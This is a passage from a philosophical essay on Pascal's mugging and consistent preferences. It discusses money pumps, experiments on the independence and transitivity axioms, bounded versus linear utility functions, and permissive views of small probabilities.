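The example shows that if you always act on these preferences, the right series of offers will leave you worse off. It doesn't show that you will lose money, because someone would have to know your preferences and make the offers, and you would have to accept all of them. If you stop after the first trade, you have a ticket you like better than the original, even after paying the dollar. But to stop there, you have to turn down Cardiff, which you would rather have.

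The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a person who is content to do that. This person picks the option they would choose if they could have any of the three, plans how to get it, and ignores later temptations. Some decision theorists think it's irrational to stick to a plan you would now prefer to abandon, but Carlsmith doesn't. The plan is less useful if you can't foresee the offers. Someone who has chosen chocolate ice cream over vanilla might learn that strawberry is also available and pay to switch to vanilla. Carlsmith's imagined person roughly estimates the losses from such surprises and decides they are tolerable.

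*Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, describes a cruder way to avoid a sure loss. Suppose you think a coin has a two-thirds chance of landing heads and also a two-thirds chance of landing tails. Given those beliefs, it is fair to risk $2 to win $1 on heads, and fair to do the same on tails. If you make both bets, you lose $1 however the coin lands. But you could refuse to bet, even at odds that look generous given your stated beliefs. Alexander calls this being "too stupid to be tricked effectively". In his experience, people regularly know which bets to refuse without knowing enough to correct their beliefs.

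This kind of caution isn't reliable. One of Alexander's readers said a friend once promised a stranger that $50,000 would appear on his doorstep the next morning if he handed over $5. After five or ten minutes of conversation, the stranger was about to give up his last $5, which he needed to get home. He stopped only because the reader burst out laughing.

### What it costs to become consistent

People who use money pumps to argue for consistency sometimes describe it as free money, since all you have to do is stop trading in circles. Carlsmith objects that people often have good reasons for every preference in the circle. Consider three worlds, in which a life with a well-being of zero is just barely not worth living:

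| World | 100 people | A million lizards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99 each | do not exist |
| B | 100 each | 1 each |
| C | 2 each | 2 each |

B seems better than A, because all the people gain and the lizards have lives that are worth living. C seems better than B, because well-being is more equal and higher both in total and on average. Yet many people would choose A over C, where nobody has more than a faintly pleasant life. Philosophers use the term "repugnant conclusion" for the claim that a world like C is better than one like A. Becoming consistent means giving up one of these three judgements, and saving a few dollars is a poor reason to do that.

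Carlsmith doesn't think people should pursue consistency for its own sake. You can choose B over A, C over B and A over C, and still do something when you face all three. This is unlike an outright contradiction, such as both buying a suit and not buying it, which is impossible whatever you value. If consistency is just one of the things you value, you have to weigh it against your concern for suffering, joy and death, and it's hard to see why it should always outweigh them. You also can't argue that becoming consistent will get you more utility, because until you are consistent you have no utility function to measure the gain with.

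Carlsmith still thinks transitivity is one of the last principles to give up, and gives an argument for it that doesn't involve trading. Suppose you prefer apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. You can choose between two gambles on a coin flip.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | apples | pears |
| Second gamble | oranges | grapes |
| Second gamble, sides swapped | grapes | oranges |

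You like the first gamble better than the second however the coin lands. But if you swap the heads and tails prizes in the second gamble, you like it better than the first however the coin lands, although your chance of getting each fruit hasn't changed. So if you care only about those chances, you should choose the first gamble over the second and also the second over the first, which is impossible. You can avoid this by caring which fruit goes with heads, or by denying that you should prefer a gamble that turns out better however the coin lands. Either seems a lot to accept to keep a circular preference about fruit, though perhaps not to keep all three judgements about the lizards.

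### Repairing preferences locally

One compromise, suggested by Kaj Sotala, is to fix circular trades one at a time, as they come up. The owner of the Amsterdam ticket might lose $3, notice what happened, and decide that Cardiff is better than Amsterdam after all.

A repair like this can create a new circle. Suppose you also prefer Amsterdam to Lisbon, and Lisbon to both Cardiff and Bangkok. After the repair, you prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam, Amsterdam to Lisbon, and Lisbon to Cardiff. If you had instead reversed your preference for Bangkok over Amsterdam, your ranking of all four cities would have been consistent: Amsterdam, Lisbon, Cardiff, Bangkok. It therefore helps to look at related preferences before changing one, but you don't have to consider every gamble anyone could describe.

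Local repair gives someone who refuses to pay Pascal's mugger little reason to change their preferences. The refusal isn't part of a circular trade unless somebody constructs one, as Kosonen did for people who ignore small probabilities. Even then, the person could decline one of the trades.

### Treating decision theory as optional

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, responds to Beckstead and Thomas, who argued that every way of ranking gambles is fanatical, timid or non-transitive. Schwitzgebel adds a fourth possibility, which is not to apply a formal theory to the devil's offers. Physicists have two excellent theories, quantum mechanics and general relativity, that they haven't reconciled, and they don't insist on applying both to every problem. Similarly, Schwitzgebel thinks that decision theory stops working when probabilities are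 tiny enough or values huge enough, and that people can then rationally disregard it. He says there is no exact point at which this happens.

Another philosopher, Richard Chappell, objected that it makes no difference whether the theory is formal. If you are disposed to respond in some way to each of the devil's offers, your dispositions must have one of the three faults. Schwitzgebel replied that he doesn't have to commit himself in advance. If the devil appeared, it would upset so many of Schwitzgebel's beliefs about the world that he can't say now what he ought to do, and there might be no single most reasonable choice.

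That answer is fair for an offer nobody will ever make. It is less satisfactory for Pascal's mugging, because anyone could make the mugger's offer. Schwitzgebel can tell you to ignore the mugger because his story is so improbable, but can't give you a general theory of how probable a story must be before you should take it seriously. Whether this is a defect depends on what you want from a theory. You can decide whether to hand over $5 without one, but if you want to know how much to spend on preventing an unlikely catastrophe, you may not be able to tell whether its probability is small enough to ignore.

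### The case for a consistent ranking

Others think consistency demands so little that there is no reason to do without it. A LessWrong contributor argued this in a discussion of what values to build into an artificial intelligence. On this view, consistency requires only a ranking of possible worlds, and you can put any world that seems acceptable to you at the top. Given unlimited power, a consistent agent can therefore bring about any acceptable outcome that an inconsistent one can. Consistent values also have the advantage that you can prove things about them.

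This shows that you can become consistent without ruling out every outcome you would be content with. But nobody has unlimited power, so people have to choose between gambles, and a ranking of worlds isn't enough to decide how likely a better world must be before you should choose it over a worse but more certain one. You need something like a utility function for that, and putting one acceptable world at the top determines almost nothing about the rest of that function. Another contributor to the discussion worried that if you start with values close to your own and pursue them as hard as you can, the results will drift further and further from what you wanted.

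### Reflective equilibrium

Most people who write about how to decide which preferences to change assume some form of reflective equilibrium, in which you adjust your principles and your particular judgements until they fit together. Alexander gives the example of Bob, who thinks that a homeless man who steals $1,000 should get ten years in prison. Later, having forgotten his answer, Bob says that a hedge fund manager who steals $1,000,000 should get five. When he sees the two answers together, he'll probably say that he was prejudiced and change them.

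Bob changes his answers because he endorses the principle that the rich should not get lighter sentences more strongly than either number. He could instead keep both numbers and reject the principle, or find a difference between the cases. One of Alexander's readers suggested that Bob may have pictured the homeless man robbing a cashier at gunpoint and the manager sitting in front of a spreadsheet. If so, he was judging violence as well as theft, and his answers may not conflict.

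A formula could fit Bob's answers by including the thief's wealth, how hungry Bob was and whether his local team had won, but he would be horrified to see it. This is another reason not to accept a utility function merely because it reproduces what somebody does.

Carlsmith compares the method to fitting a curve through data points, with intuitions as the data and principles as the curve. If there is an objective truth about what to value, intuitions may be evidence of it, and a simple curve may be closer to the truth than a complicated one. But if you're only working out what you want, there is nothing outside you for the curve to match. Carlsmith therefore warns against imagining that everyone has a hidden utility function, "like the tree inside a seed", which reflection will uncover. Several consistent sets of preferences might be equally available to you, and adopting any of them would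 mean giving up something you now care about.

Alexander applies the method to Pascal's mugging. You can't keep all three of the beliefs that multiplying probability by utility works, that you shouldn't pay, and that you should always be consistent. Alexander thought the demand for consistency was "the weakest link". One reader thought it was instead the belief that anybody has the slightest idea how to calculate the probability that the mugger will keep his word. Another said that people who refuse to pay still value consistency, and are guessing that there is a better, undiscovered formula that is consistent and tells them to refuse.

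### What people do when they see the conflict

Experimenters have tried to find out which way people adjust. Savage was an early case. In *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden discuss how he violated his own theory when Allais first presented him with the problem now called the Allais paradox. Savage thought it over, reversed one of his choices and concluded that he had "corrected an error".

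In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Slovic and Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. They gave 29 people a hypothetical choice problem like Allais's. Those who violated independence then read an argument for obeying it, and those who obeyed it read Allais's argument for violating it. When everyone chose again, violating the axiom was still the most common response.

A study of 29 people choosing between imaginary prizes is weak evidence, but an experiment at the University of Osnabrück has since obtained a similar result with 147 people and real money. Sixty of them violated independence before reading an argument and 61 did so afterwards, but many people switched. After reading the argument for the axiom, 32 of the 60 violators stopped violating it, while 33 of the other 87 people began to violate it after reading Allais's argument. At first the violations were split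 fairly evenly between the Allais pattern and its reverse, but afterwards 50 of the 61 followed the Allais pattern, the only one of the two that participants had read an argument for.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion about the axioms. Before showing any gambles, they asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which general rules they wanted their choices to follow. They explained each rule with diagrams of coloured circles. If participants picked a rule, the experimenters might later use it to make a choice for them and pay them according to the result. Participants who hadn't picked the rule would make that choice themselves. Six of the rules were standard axioms, including transitivity and independence. To check that people weren't just agreeing to everything, they also included the opposite of each axiom,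 such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A".

About 85% of people picked any given axiom as a rule they wanted to follow, and about 10% picked its opposite. They then chose between gambles that the experimenters had selected to produce violations. People who wanted to follow an axiom were no more likely to obey it than those who didn't. Finally, they saw each conflict between their rules and their choices, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

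| Rule they had picked and violated | Changed their choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Opposite of transitivity | 0% | 50% | 23% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposite of independence | 24% | 28% | 38% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck infer that many violations of the axioms are mistakes by people's own standards. The inference is convincing for transitivity, though it rests on only 41 violations. It is much less convincing for independence. People left nearly half of the conflicts between their choices and that axiom as they were, and they were not much more willing to change their choices to satisfy the axiom than to satisfy its opposite.

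Nielsen and Rehbeck's follow-up with 500 people online, which tested only independence, strengthens that doubt. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, whether the rule was the axiom or its opposite. Those who did well on a test of careful reasoning were about as likely to drop the axiom as to revise their choices, while those who did badly were twice as likely to revise their choices as to drop the axiom. If violating independence were a simple error, you would expect careful reasoners to be the most likely to correct it.

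The two lines of research conflict less than their main results suggest. Slovic and Tversky tested only independence, while Nielsen and Rehbeck's figure of 47% combines it with axioms that people follow more willingly. The methods also differ. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants approved of rules about coloured circles, which is easy to do, and may then have wanted to stand by their word. Slovic and Tversky's participants had made no such commitment, and they considered arguments about the specific choices they faced. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, a 2026 working paper, draws the same distinction between the two methods and counts only a handful of experiments of either kind since 2010.

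Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one axiom at a time. They found that people were reliably more willing to revise their choices for an axiom than for its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and a rule about menus. The menu rule says that if you would choose fish from a menu of fish, chicken and pasta, you should also choose fish when pasta is removed. They then tested this rule on 451 new people. Those who had picked and violated it corrected 21% of their violations on average, against 7% for its opposite. The difference is clear, but people left most violations uncorrected, and 51% had picked the opposite rule, which suggests that many of them hadn't understood it.

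To explain the result on independence, Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may reject the axiom or may find it too complicated to recognise when they have broken it. Rejection doesn't fit well with the finding that only 16% of conflicts led people to drop the rule. Difficulty can't fully explain the result either, since almost half of the violators in the Osnabrück study were unmoved after reading how the axiom applied to their own choices. Some people may also have been tired. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment that produced more conflicts to review, people ignored 33% of the first conflicts they saw and 65% of the last.

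People may be more willing to revise their choices when the decision is more familiar. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments. They presented the same decisions in different ways, then pointed out where the answers conflicted and asked the students to reconsider. The revised choices were on average more consistent with almost all the axioms.

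### How much consistency to aim for

Together, the arguments give people good reason to break a circle of preferences when they notice one, unless they care more about each preference in it than about what they lose by keeping the circle. The arguments give much weaker support to the independence axiom. Many people approve of it in general but keep their choices that violate it, even after seeing what it requires. Neither the money pumps nor the experiments show that anyone must work out preferences over every conceivable gamble.

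Eliminating circular preferences doesn't give you a utility function if your preferences still violate independence. You have to choose a utility function only if you also accept independence and want it to apply even to choices as strange as the one the mugger offers.

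## Choosing a consistent utility function that stays close to normal judgement

Anyone who does want a utility function that covers the mugger's offer has to decide which one to adopt. The second half of entirelyuseless's comment gives advice about this in a few sentences, which we can set out as an argument:

1. People's preferences are only partly consistent, but they can try to make them more so.
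2. There are two ways to do this. You can adopt "some crazy consistency very different from normal", or you can become more normal and more consistent at the same time.
3. The second way is better.
4. Anyone with an unbounded utility function would have to pay the mugger, which is insane.
5. So you should choose a bounded utility function.

The conclusion follows only if a bounded utility function doesn't require anything equally crazy. The comment doesn't discuss whether it does, but people with bounded utility may need to know about ancient Egypt before deciding how many lives to create, and they sometimes turn down any gain, however large, to avoid a tiny risk.

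An ordinary person who refuses the mugger is already normal, so it is also unclear how they could become more normal. If they change some preferences to make them consistent, they can at best stay as close as possible to their original preferences. Bostrom's Pascal could become more normal, because he has talked himself into valuing each additional happy day equally and would be closer to ordinary judgement if he stopped.

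### Six judgements and three ways to revise them

We can choose a utility function by listing our current judgements and scoring each by how confident we are in it. For each proposed function, we then add up the scores of the judgements it would make us give up. The function with the lowest total is the closest to our present judgement.

Suppose 10 billion happy lives have existed so far, and let N be the number there will ever have been. Saving a life adds one to N. As before, $5 given to charity saves a thousandth of a life, and you believe the mugger's promise to save lives with probability 10^(−15). Compare three options:

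- a linear utility function, u(N) = N
- the bounded utility function u(N) = N/(N + 10^10)
- a rule similar to Barrett's, which isn't a utility function: ignore any chance below one in a million that your choice will make a difference, and otherwise maximise the expected number of lives

The table shows which judgements each option lets you keep. The last two columns give the confidence of two imaginary people. Ann finds the mugging and the gamble with civilisation outrageous, while Ben thinks more like a total utilitarian.

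| Judgement | Linear | Bounded | Ignoring small chances | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the mugger whatever he promises | No | Yes | Yes | 10 | 6 |
| Value saving 10,000 lives about ten times as much as saving 1,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Keep a sure 10^100 people over a 10% chance of 10^102 | No | Yes | No | 7 | 2 |
| Accept a 0.1% risk for a tenfold gain, however much you have | Yes | No | Yes | 4 | 7 |
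| Disregard ancient Egypt | Yes | No | Yes | 5 | 9 |
| Choose as in the Allais pattern | No | No | No | 2 | 1 |

With the linear function, you pay the mugger once he promises to save more than a trillion lives. With the bounded function, you refuse him, but you also refuse the 0.1% risk once you are sure of adding about 18 trillion lives. If you ignore small chances, you accept that risk about 13,800 times in a row before your chance of success gets too small to count. None of the three options reproduces the Allais pattern. With lives in place of pounds, they all make you prefer an 80% chance of saving 4,000 people to saving 3,000 for certain, and a 20% chance of saving 4,000 to a 25% chance of saving 3,000.

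No other utility function would keep all six judgements either. None fits the Allais pattern, and none fits both the first judgement and the fourth. As the devil's offers illustrated, anyone with a utility function who always accepts a 0.1% risk for a tenfold gain is a fanatic, and would pay the mugger if promised enough.

Adding up the confidence that each person would have to give up produces these totals:

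| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 19 | 9 |
| Bounded | 11 | 17 |
| Ignoring small chances | 9 | 3 |

On these totals, ignoring small chances is best for both. It keeps every judgement that the linear function keeps, and also lets people refuse the mugger. But it violates independence, which exposes people to Kosonen's money pump. Wilkinson also warns that people who reject fanaticism may have to accept judgements they know they would reject if they learned more. Kosonen's ticket holder, for example, gives up a ticket that offers a chance of $10 billion, although they know they would want it back if they learned it was valid, and wouldn't care if they learned it wasn't. This can't happen to someone who maximises a bounded utility function.

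So we also need a number for how much each person minds that kind of inconsistency. If Ann's number is 5, her penalty for ignoring small chances is 14, and the bounded function is best, with a penalty of 11. With the same number, Ben's penalty for ignoring small chances is 8, so he should still ignore them. If his number is 10, that penalty is 13, and he should adopt the linear function. Each option is therefore best for somebody. If either of them didn't mind inconsistency at all, they could keep all six judgements.

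The shape of the bounded function matters too. The exponential curve mentioned earlier, here 1 − e^(−N/10^10), also lets you disregard ancient Egypt. Ann then gives up only 6 and Ben only 8, less than he gives up with the linear function. But this curve has no lower limit, so it doesn't protect you from threats. If you also want to refuse every threat, Ann's total rises to 16 and Ben's to 14, and the curve loses its advantage for both.

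Entirelyuseless's advice is right for Ann but wrong for Ben. You would have to show that Ben's confidence is misplaced to defend the advice for everyone.

### Whether to trust normal judgement about large numbers

Judgements about large numbers may well be mistaken. People often feel no more strongly about 10,000 lives than about 1,000. If the second row of the table were based on that feeling, it would list the two as mattering about equally, and none of the three options would fit it. The row is instead based on what people tend to say after thinking about it. If we correct our feelings about numbers of lives, perhaps we should also correct our reaction to the mugger.

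One of Mennen's readers objected that reporting our current intuitions doesn't settle anything, because the purpose of discussing strange cases like Pascal's mugging is to decide whether to overrule those intuitions. The reader admitted that they would probably give the same amount to charity if the best charities were ten times more effective, but they didn't conclude that their "real" ethics was indifferent to the number of lives saved. They thought most people work out their ethics through reflective equilibrium and can reject an intuition when they notice that it ignores scale.

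Mennen replied that you need a specific reason to override an intuition. His point about sharp bends in the utility curve is one for thousands of lives, but it doesn't apply to astronomical numbers, and he had not found another that convinced him. He also thought the reader had misdescribed the debate, because people who discuss the mugging usually look for a way to justify their refusal to pay. If they were asking whether to overrule it, some would multiply the estimated probability by the stakes, find that paying comes out far ahead and consider the problem solved, but hardly anyone regards that as a solution.

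He is right that a general warning about scale neglect isn't enough. People may misjudge large numbers, but knowing that doesn't settle how much a trillion trillion lives should matter. Another reader came closer to giving the kind of reason Mennen wanted. This reader thought it would be condescending to tell someone that their experience matters less because somebody else has already had a similar one. A pig on a factory farm wants its suffering to stop, however many other pigs are in the same condition.

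Mennen answered that the value of repeating an experience falls faster the more similar the repetitions are. This may be plausible for exact copies, but it is a weaker answer for different people, because their lives differ. The reader's point gives us some reason to be less confident about keeping the civilisation of 10^100 people. But you can believe that every life is equally valuable and still refuse to risk all of them for a chance of more, so the point isn't decisive.

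Mennen conceded that nobody can objectively separate a person's preferences from their biases. He judged a preference by how strongly the person holds it and how good the arguments against it are. By that test, he would keep his refusal to gamble with civilisation even if the same habits of thought lead to mistakes elsewhere. But Ben could keep his conviction that ancient Egypt is irrelevant by the same test.

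The two also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. The reader thought that anyone who says the rest of the universe affects the value of an experience should have to show it. Mennen answered that human values are complicated and linear functions are a very special case among possible utility functions, so anyone who claims ours is linear should have to explain why. The answer affects the totals, because we start by doubting Ann's judgements if we treat linear utility as the default, and Ben's if we don't.

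Reflection can also weaken judgements that count against a bound. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, imagines that a black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years. Humanity can build one of two spacecraft to let a few people escape. The first works only if one theory of physics is true, and the second only if an equally likely rival theory is. If the first theory is true, the universe is so large that it almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations, whereas if the second is true, we are probably alone.

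Each design gives humanity a 50% chance of surviving, and nothing we do will affect the other civilisations. If only the effects of our choices mattered, the designs would be equally good. Tarsney nevertheless thinks it entirely reasonable to prefer the second, because the universe will then probably contain flourishing life whichever theory is true. He would allow people to choose it even at some extra cost. The bounded function in the table also favours the second design, since humanity's survival adds less utility to a universe already full of life. People who agree with him should be less sure that distant, unaffected lives never matter, even if they still find it absurd to consult an Egyptologist.

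### Judgements as points on a graph

If many of our judgements are likely to be wrong, we should let fewer of them influence us. In *Why health is not special*, the economist Robin Hanson compares moral theorising to drawing a curve through unreliable data. The more error you expect in the data, the less you should bend the curve to pass through each point. In ethics, this means preferring simpler principles that depend less on context, possibly ones as simple as utilitarianism. That would favour Ben's linear function, which has no halfway point or other number to adjust.

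Birnbaum (2025), in *Against being fanatical*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the same comparison to argue against fanaticism. In his graphs, each point is an intuition about a case, and the line is a theory. A straighter line represents a simpler theory. The best theory strikes a balance between being simple and staying close to the points, and some points matter more than others. Birnbaum gives no formula, but his idea amounts to choosing the theory with the lowest value of

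w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + λC

Here d₁ is how far the theory departs from the first intuition, w₁ is how important that intuition is, C is the theory's complexity, and λ is how much you care about simplicity. Our comparison for Ann and Ben has the same form, except that each d is either 0 or 1 and the last term measures inconsistency instead of complexity.

Birnbaum mainly argues that λ isn't infinite. Utilitarianism relies on several axioms, and someone could propose a theory with only one or two axioms, which would fit far fewer intuitions. Almost nobody does, which suggests that people are willing to accept some complexity to fit more intuitions. So if an intuition is important enough, a theory can make an exception for it. He proposes maximising expected value "except when there is pascal's mugging". He compares this to threshold deontology, on which you should obey certain moral rules until the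 consequences of obeying them become bad enough.

A commenter asked what the numbers on the graph's axes meant and which decision the method would change. The commenter also doubted that anyone could draw a sensible curve through the St Petersburg gamble, because averaging a normal intuition with an infinite expected value still gives infinity. Birnbaum answered that the graph was only a toy example, and that it measures how strongly an intuition pulls on us rather than the value of an outcome. His answer deals with the infinity but doesn't give values for w and λ. He accepts that people may reasonably choose different weights, but thinks stating them openly is still an improvement.

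His exception also needs a boundary. He points out that we wear seat belts and take other precautions against unlikely events, so a low probability alone doesn't make something a mugging. He admits that his rule doesn't specify exactly where muggings begin, and replies that nobody else knows either. But a bounded utility function does determine the threshold in every case, though it may be a bad threshold.

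Birnbaum and entirelyuseless also trade off different things. Simplicity and consistency often go together, but a very complicated utility function can be consistent, and a simple rule such as "ignore chances below one in a million" can expose you to a money pump. Birnbaum's exception makes the theory more complicated and may also make it inconsistent. If you make an exception for muggers but not for other small chances, someone might offer you the mugger's gamble under another description.

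Making too many exceptions is also a danger. A rule that lists all six judgements in the table would fit them, but it wouldn't help you with a seventh case. Statisticians call this overfitting, which means following the data so closely that a model also captures its errors. The philosopher Audrey Powers argues in *Moral Overfitting* that moral philosophers do too little to guard against it. She thinks they often build models much as biologists do, in this case to predict what would be right in a given situation. A good model can leave out a great deal and still predict accurately, while one that matches every intuition may do worse in new cases.

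Her argument supports having few exceptions, but it isn't a reason to choose a linear function over a bounded one. The bounded function in the table has only one adjustable number, k, and gives an answer in any new case where we can supply the probabilities and the number of lives, though a simple function can still be wrong.

Powers assumes that there are moral facts for a model to predict, though she doubts that her project strictly needs this assumption. Zhao argues in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* that the assumption matters for the whole practice of letting consistency and simplicity override our intuitions. The most natural justification for this practice is that it brings us closer to moral truth, so if there is no moral truth, the practice may have no justification.

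This makes it harder to argue that Ann should pay. If she is trying to discover how much lives really matter, her intuition could be wrong, and a simpler theory might be more accurate. If she is only making her own preferences more consistent, a theory is wrong about her only if it doesn't match what she would accept after thinking it over. A linear function's simplicity then gives her little reason to change her mind.

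### Many bounds fit equally well

Suppose Ann accepts the advice and looks for a bounded function of the form N/(N + k). The table used k = 10^10, but any k from one million to 900 billion leaves the answers in all six rows unchanged. Under any of these functions, she would refuse the mugger and value 10,000 lives about ten times as much as 1,000.

Yet the functions rank other choices differently. Suppose Ann can add 10 billion lives for certain or take a 10% chance of adding a trillion. If k is one million, the certain option is about five times as good as the gamble. If k is 900 billion, the gamble is almost five times as good as the certain option. Ann could add her judgement about this choice to the list, but she may not have one. If she has to invent it, she is choosing the bound rather than discovering it from judgements she already holds.

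The upper end of the range comes from her estimate that the mugger is honest with probability 10^(−15). If she had said 10^(−20), k could be as large as about 10^17. Few people could justify choosing one of these estimates over the other, so even a firm refusal to pay leaves the bound very uncertain.

One of Mennen's readers suggested setting the bound by comparison with risks you already ignore, such as being killed by lightning or an earthquake while you are making up your mind. It would be strange to ignore those risks and still take account of something vastly less likely, so the bound should be low enough to make such remote chances irrelevant. But lightning is equally likely to strike whatever you decide, so even a fanatic can leave it out of the calculation, and ignoring it isn't evidence of how much you value anything.

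Another reader wondered whether we could distinguish a bounded function from an unbounded one. In his view, people demand more evidence for a claim that something is enormously valuable than for an ordinary factual claim. You could say that 3↑↑↑3 people are suffering, but to fully appreciate it you would have to live for 3↑↑↑3 years and get to know them all. Someone might therefore have unbounded utility and never act on its most extreme values. The reader wasn't sure that people's utilities are defined well enough for bounded and unbounded utility to differ.

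A bound alone doesn't keep anyone close to normal judgement, either. Tarsney describes a bounded utility function that is exactly linear up to a vast number of blissful lives, such as Graham's number, which is far larger than 3↑↑↑↑3. A person with that function would pay a mugger who promised to save 3↑↑↑↑3 lives, unless they thought there was almost no chance he was honest. More generally, for any finite list of gambles, some bounded function ranks them exactly as a linear function would. Entirelyuseless should therefore have recommended a bound low enough that a person would refuse muggers. Some of Ann's functions have such a bound, but Tarsney's example doesn't.

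### Using a theory only where it works

Entirelyuseless offers a choice between two kinds of consistency. You could instead use expected utility for most decisions and stop where its advice becomes too strange. Peter McLaughlin's *Getting on a different train* (2022) discusses the difficulty of deciding where to stop. McLaughlin borrows a metaphor from the writer Sam Atis, who describes following utilitarian reasoning to increasingly absurd conclusions as riding "the train to Crazy Town".

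One example is a button with a 51% chance of doubling all the welfare in the world and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Each press raises expected welfare by 2%. After 100 presses, expected welfare is about seven times its starting level, but the chance that anything still exists is about 6 in 10^30. Most people want to stop pressing at some point, even though the argument for the next press is always the same.

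McLaughlin uses an argument that the economist Tyler Cowen published in 1996. It compares two options, A and B, where A is better in every way except perhaps the amount of welfare it contains. If you keep adding welfare to B and change nothing else, either B eventually becomes better than A, in which case welfare can outweigh everything else you care about, or A stays better no matter how much you add. McLaughlin says that in the second case, additional welfare matters less and less, until it hardly matters at all.

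For utility functions, this is the choice between unbounded and bounded utility. A can stay ahead for good only if the total value of all the additions is limited. It isn't enough for each addition to matter less than the last, since that is also true of the logarithmic function, which is unbounded.

Cowen's argument covers only theories that can compare any two options. McLaughlin is a little over 60% confident that we should give up such theories. On the view he favours, some values are incommensurable, meaning there is no common scale for weighing them. As you add welfare to option B, you may reach a point at which neither option is better, but they aren't equally good either. You then have to use your judgement. Welfare never automatically outweighs everything else, and you don't have to say that it stops mattering beyond some number of lives.

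He doesn't think a rule can tell us when to switch from theory to judgement, because such a rule would be another general theory that we could push to absurd conclusions in the same way. Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, he holds that it can be reasonable to insist on a line even if there is no special reason to draw it in one place rather than another. He suggests that where we draw it depends on the social setting in which we are reasoning. For example, calculation is useful for comparing charities because they differ greatly in how much good they do and people have measured those differences.

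A commenter thought this left three options: use no principles, follow them even when their implications are crazy, or follow them until their implications become too crazy and then abandon them. McLaughlin replied that the last option has several versions, such as using several principles until they conflict, or using a single principle until you can't tell how it applies. Another commenter asked why a principle must guide us in every situation, when one that guided us in many would already be useful.

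This approach is attractive for Pascal's mugging because you can donate to the charity that saves ten times as many lives and ignore the mugger, without ever working out a utility function for 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The drawback is that two people can stop following the reasoning at different points, and neither can show that the other has made a mistake. The approach would also allow someone to reject every argument for preventing an unlikely disaster as "too crazy".

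### Leaving some preferences open

Tarsney's Constrained Permissivism is a more precise way to avoid choosing between fanaticism and a definite bound. Permissivism holds that rationality allows more than one attitude to a tiny chance of something enormous. You may maximise any bounded utility function that ranks better outcomes above worse ones. You may also have incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options you neither prefer one nor regard them as equally good.

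He still rules out being fanatical about every choice, because fanatics who face St Petersburg gambles can end up certain to do worse than they could have. He also rules out always preferring a sure improvement to a small enough shift in probability, because that leads to circular preferences.

A gap in your preferences differs from indifference. Suppose you can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10^15. If you were indifferent, adding one more person to the 1,000 would make you prefer the certain option. If there is a gap, you might still have no preference between saving 1,001 people and taking the chance.

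Gaps in your preferences can seem to leave you open to exploitation. Suppose you can save 1,000 people for certain or decline. If you decline, you must choose between saving 999 for certain and taking the long shot. You have no preference between the long shot and saving either number, so you might decline the 1,000 and then save the 999, letting one more person die for no gain.

Tarsney's solution is to treat preferences as intentions about what you would choose. He argues that a rational person doesn't intend to take an action if every plan that includes it is worse than some other available plan. Declining the 1,000 and then saving 999 is clearly worse than saving the 1,000, so if you decline, you must intend to take the long shot. Your first choice has filled the gap in your preferences, and you will avoid the loss as long as you don't change your mind. People with complete preferences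 can also lose out by changing their minds.

Applied to the table, incomplete preferences let you accept a 0.1% risk for a tenfold gain many times and leave open when to stop until someone makes you an offer, as long as you then stick to what you decide. The bounded function instead commits you in advance to stopping at 18 trillion lives. Tarsney even allows you to maximise expected value in every choice until you meet a gamble with infinite expected value.

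Tarsney argues that such a view often permits less than it seems to, because we know so little about how many people and animals have lived and how well their lives went. Given that uncertainty, the option with the higher expected value often stochastically dominates the alternative, so we should choose it on any reasonable theory. He thinks this probably applies to a choice between spending $3,500 to save one life through public health and spending it on a tiny reduction in the risk of human extinction.

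Tarsney's argument doesn't apply when the chance is small enough compared with the burden of acting on it. You might unknowingly be carrying a new disease that could wipe out humanity, but Tarsney doesn't think you have to wear full protective equipment to work every day. The argument may still apply to Pascal's mugging. Under Tarsney's assumptions, a long shot with a large enough prize dominates a sure benefit if its chance of success is greater than the sure benefit divided by the spread of your uncertainty about the rest of the world. If $5 would save a thousandth of a life elsewhere and the mugger is honest with probability 10^(−15), a spread of more than about a trillion lives is enough. If animals count, our uncertainty about everyone who has ever lived is probably at least that large, so any reasonable theory might require you to pay once he promised enough. Under the bounded function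 in the table, you refuse him because we assumed that the past contains only 10 billion happy lives and that you know this.

If Ann's uncertainty is narrower than that, permissivism lets her refuse, whether she adopts a bounded function or leaves some preferences open. Either way, it doesn't support entirelyuseless's claim that paying is insane, so Ann can't call Ben irrational if he hands over his $5. Tarsney acknowledges that he has to give up the common intuition that it is irrational to trade a certain, very good outcome for a tiny chance of an astronomically better one.
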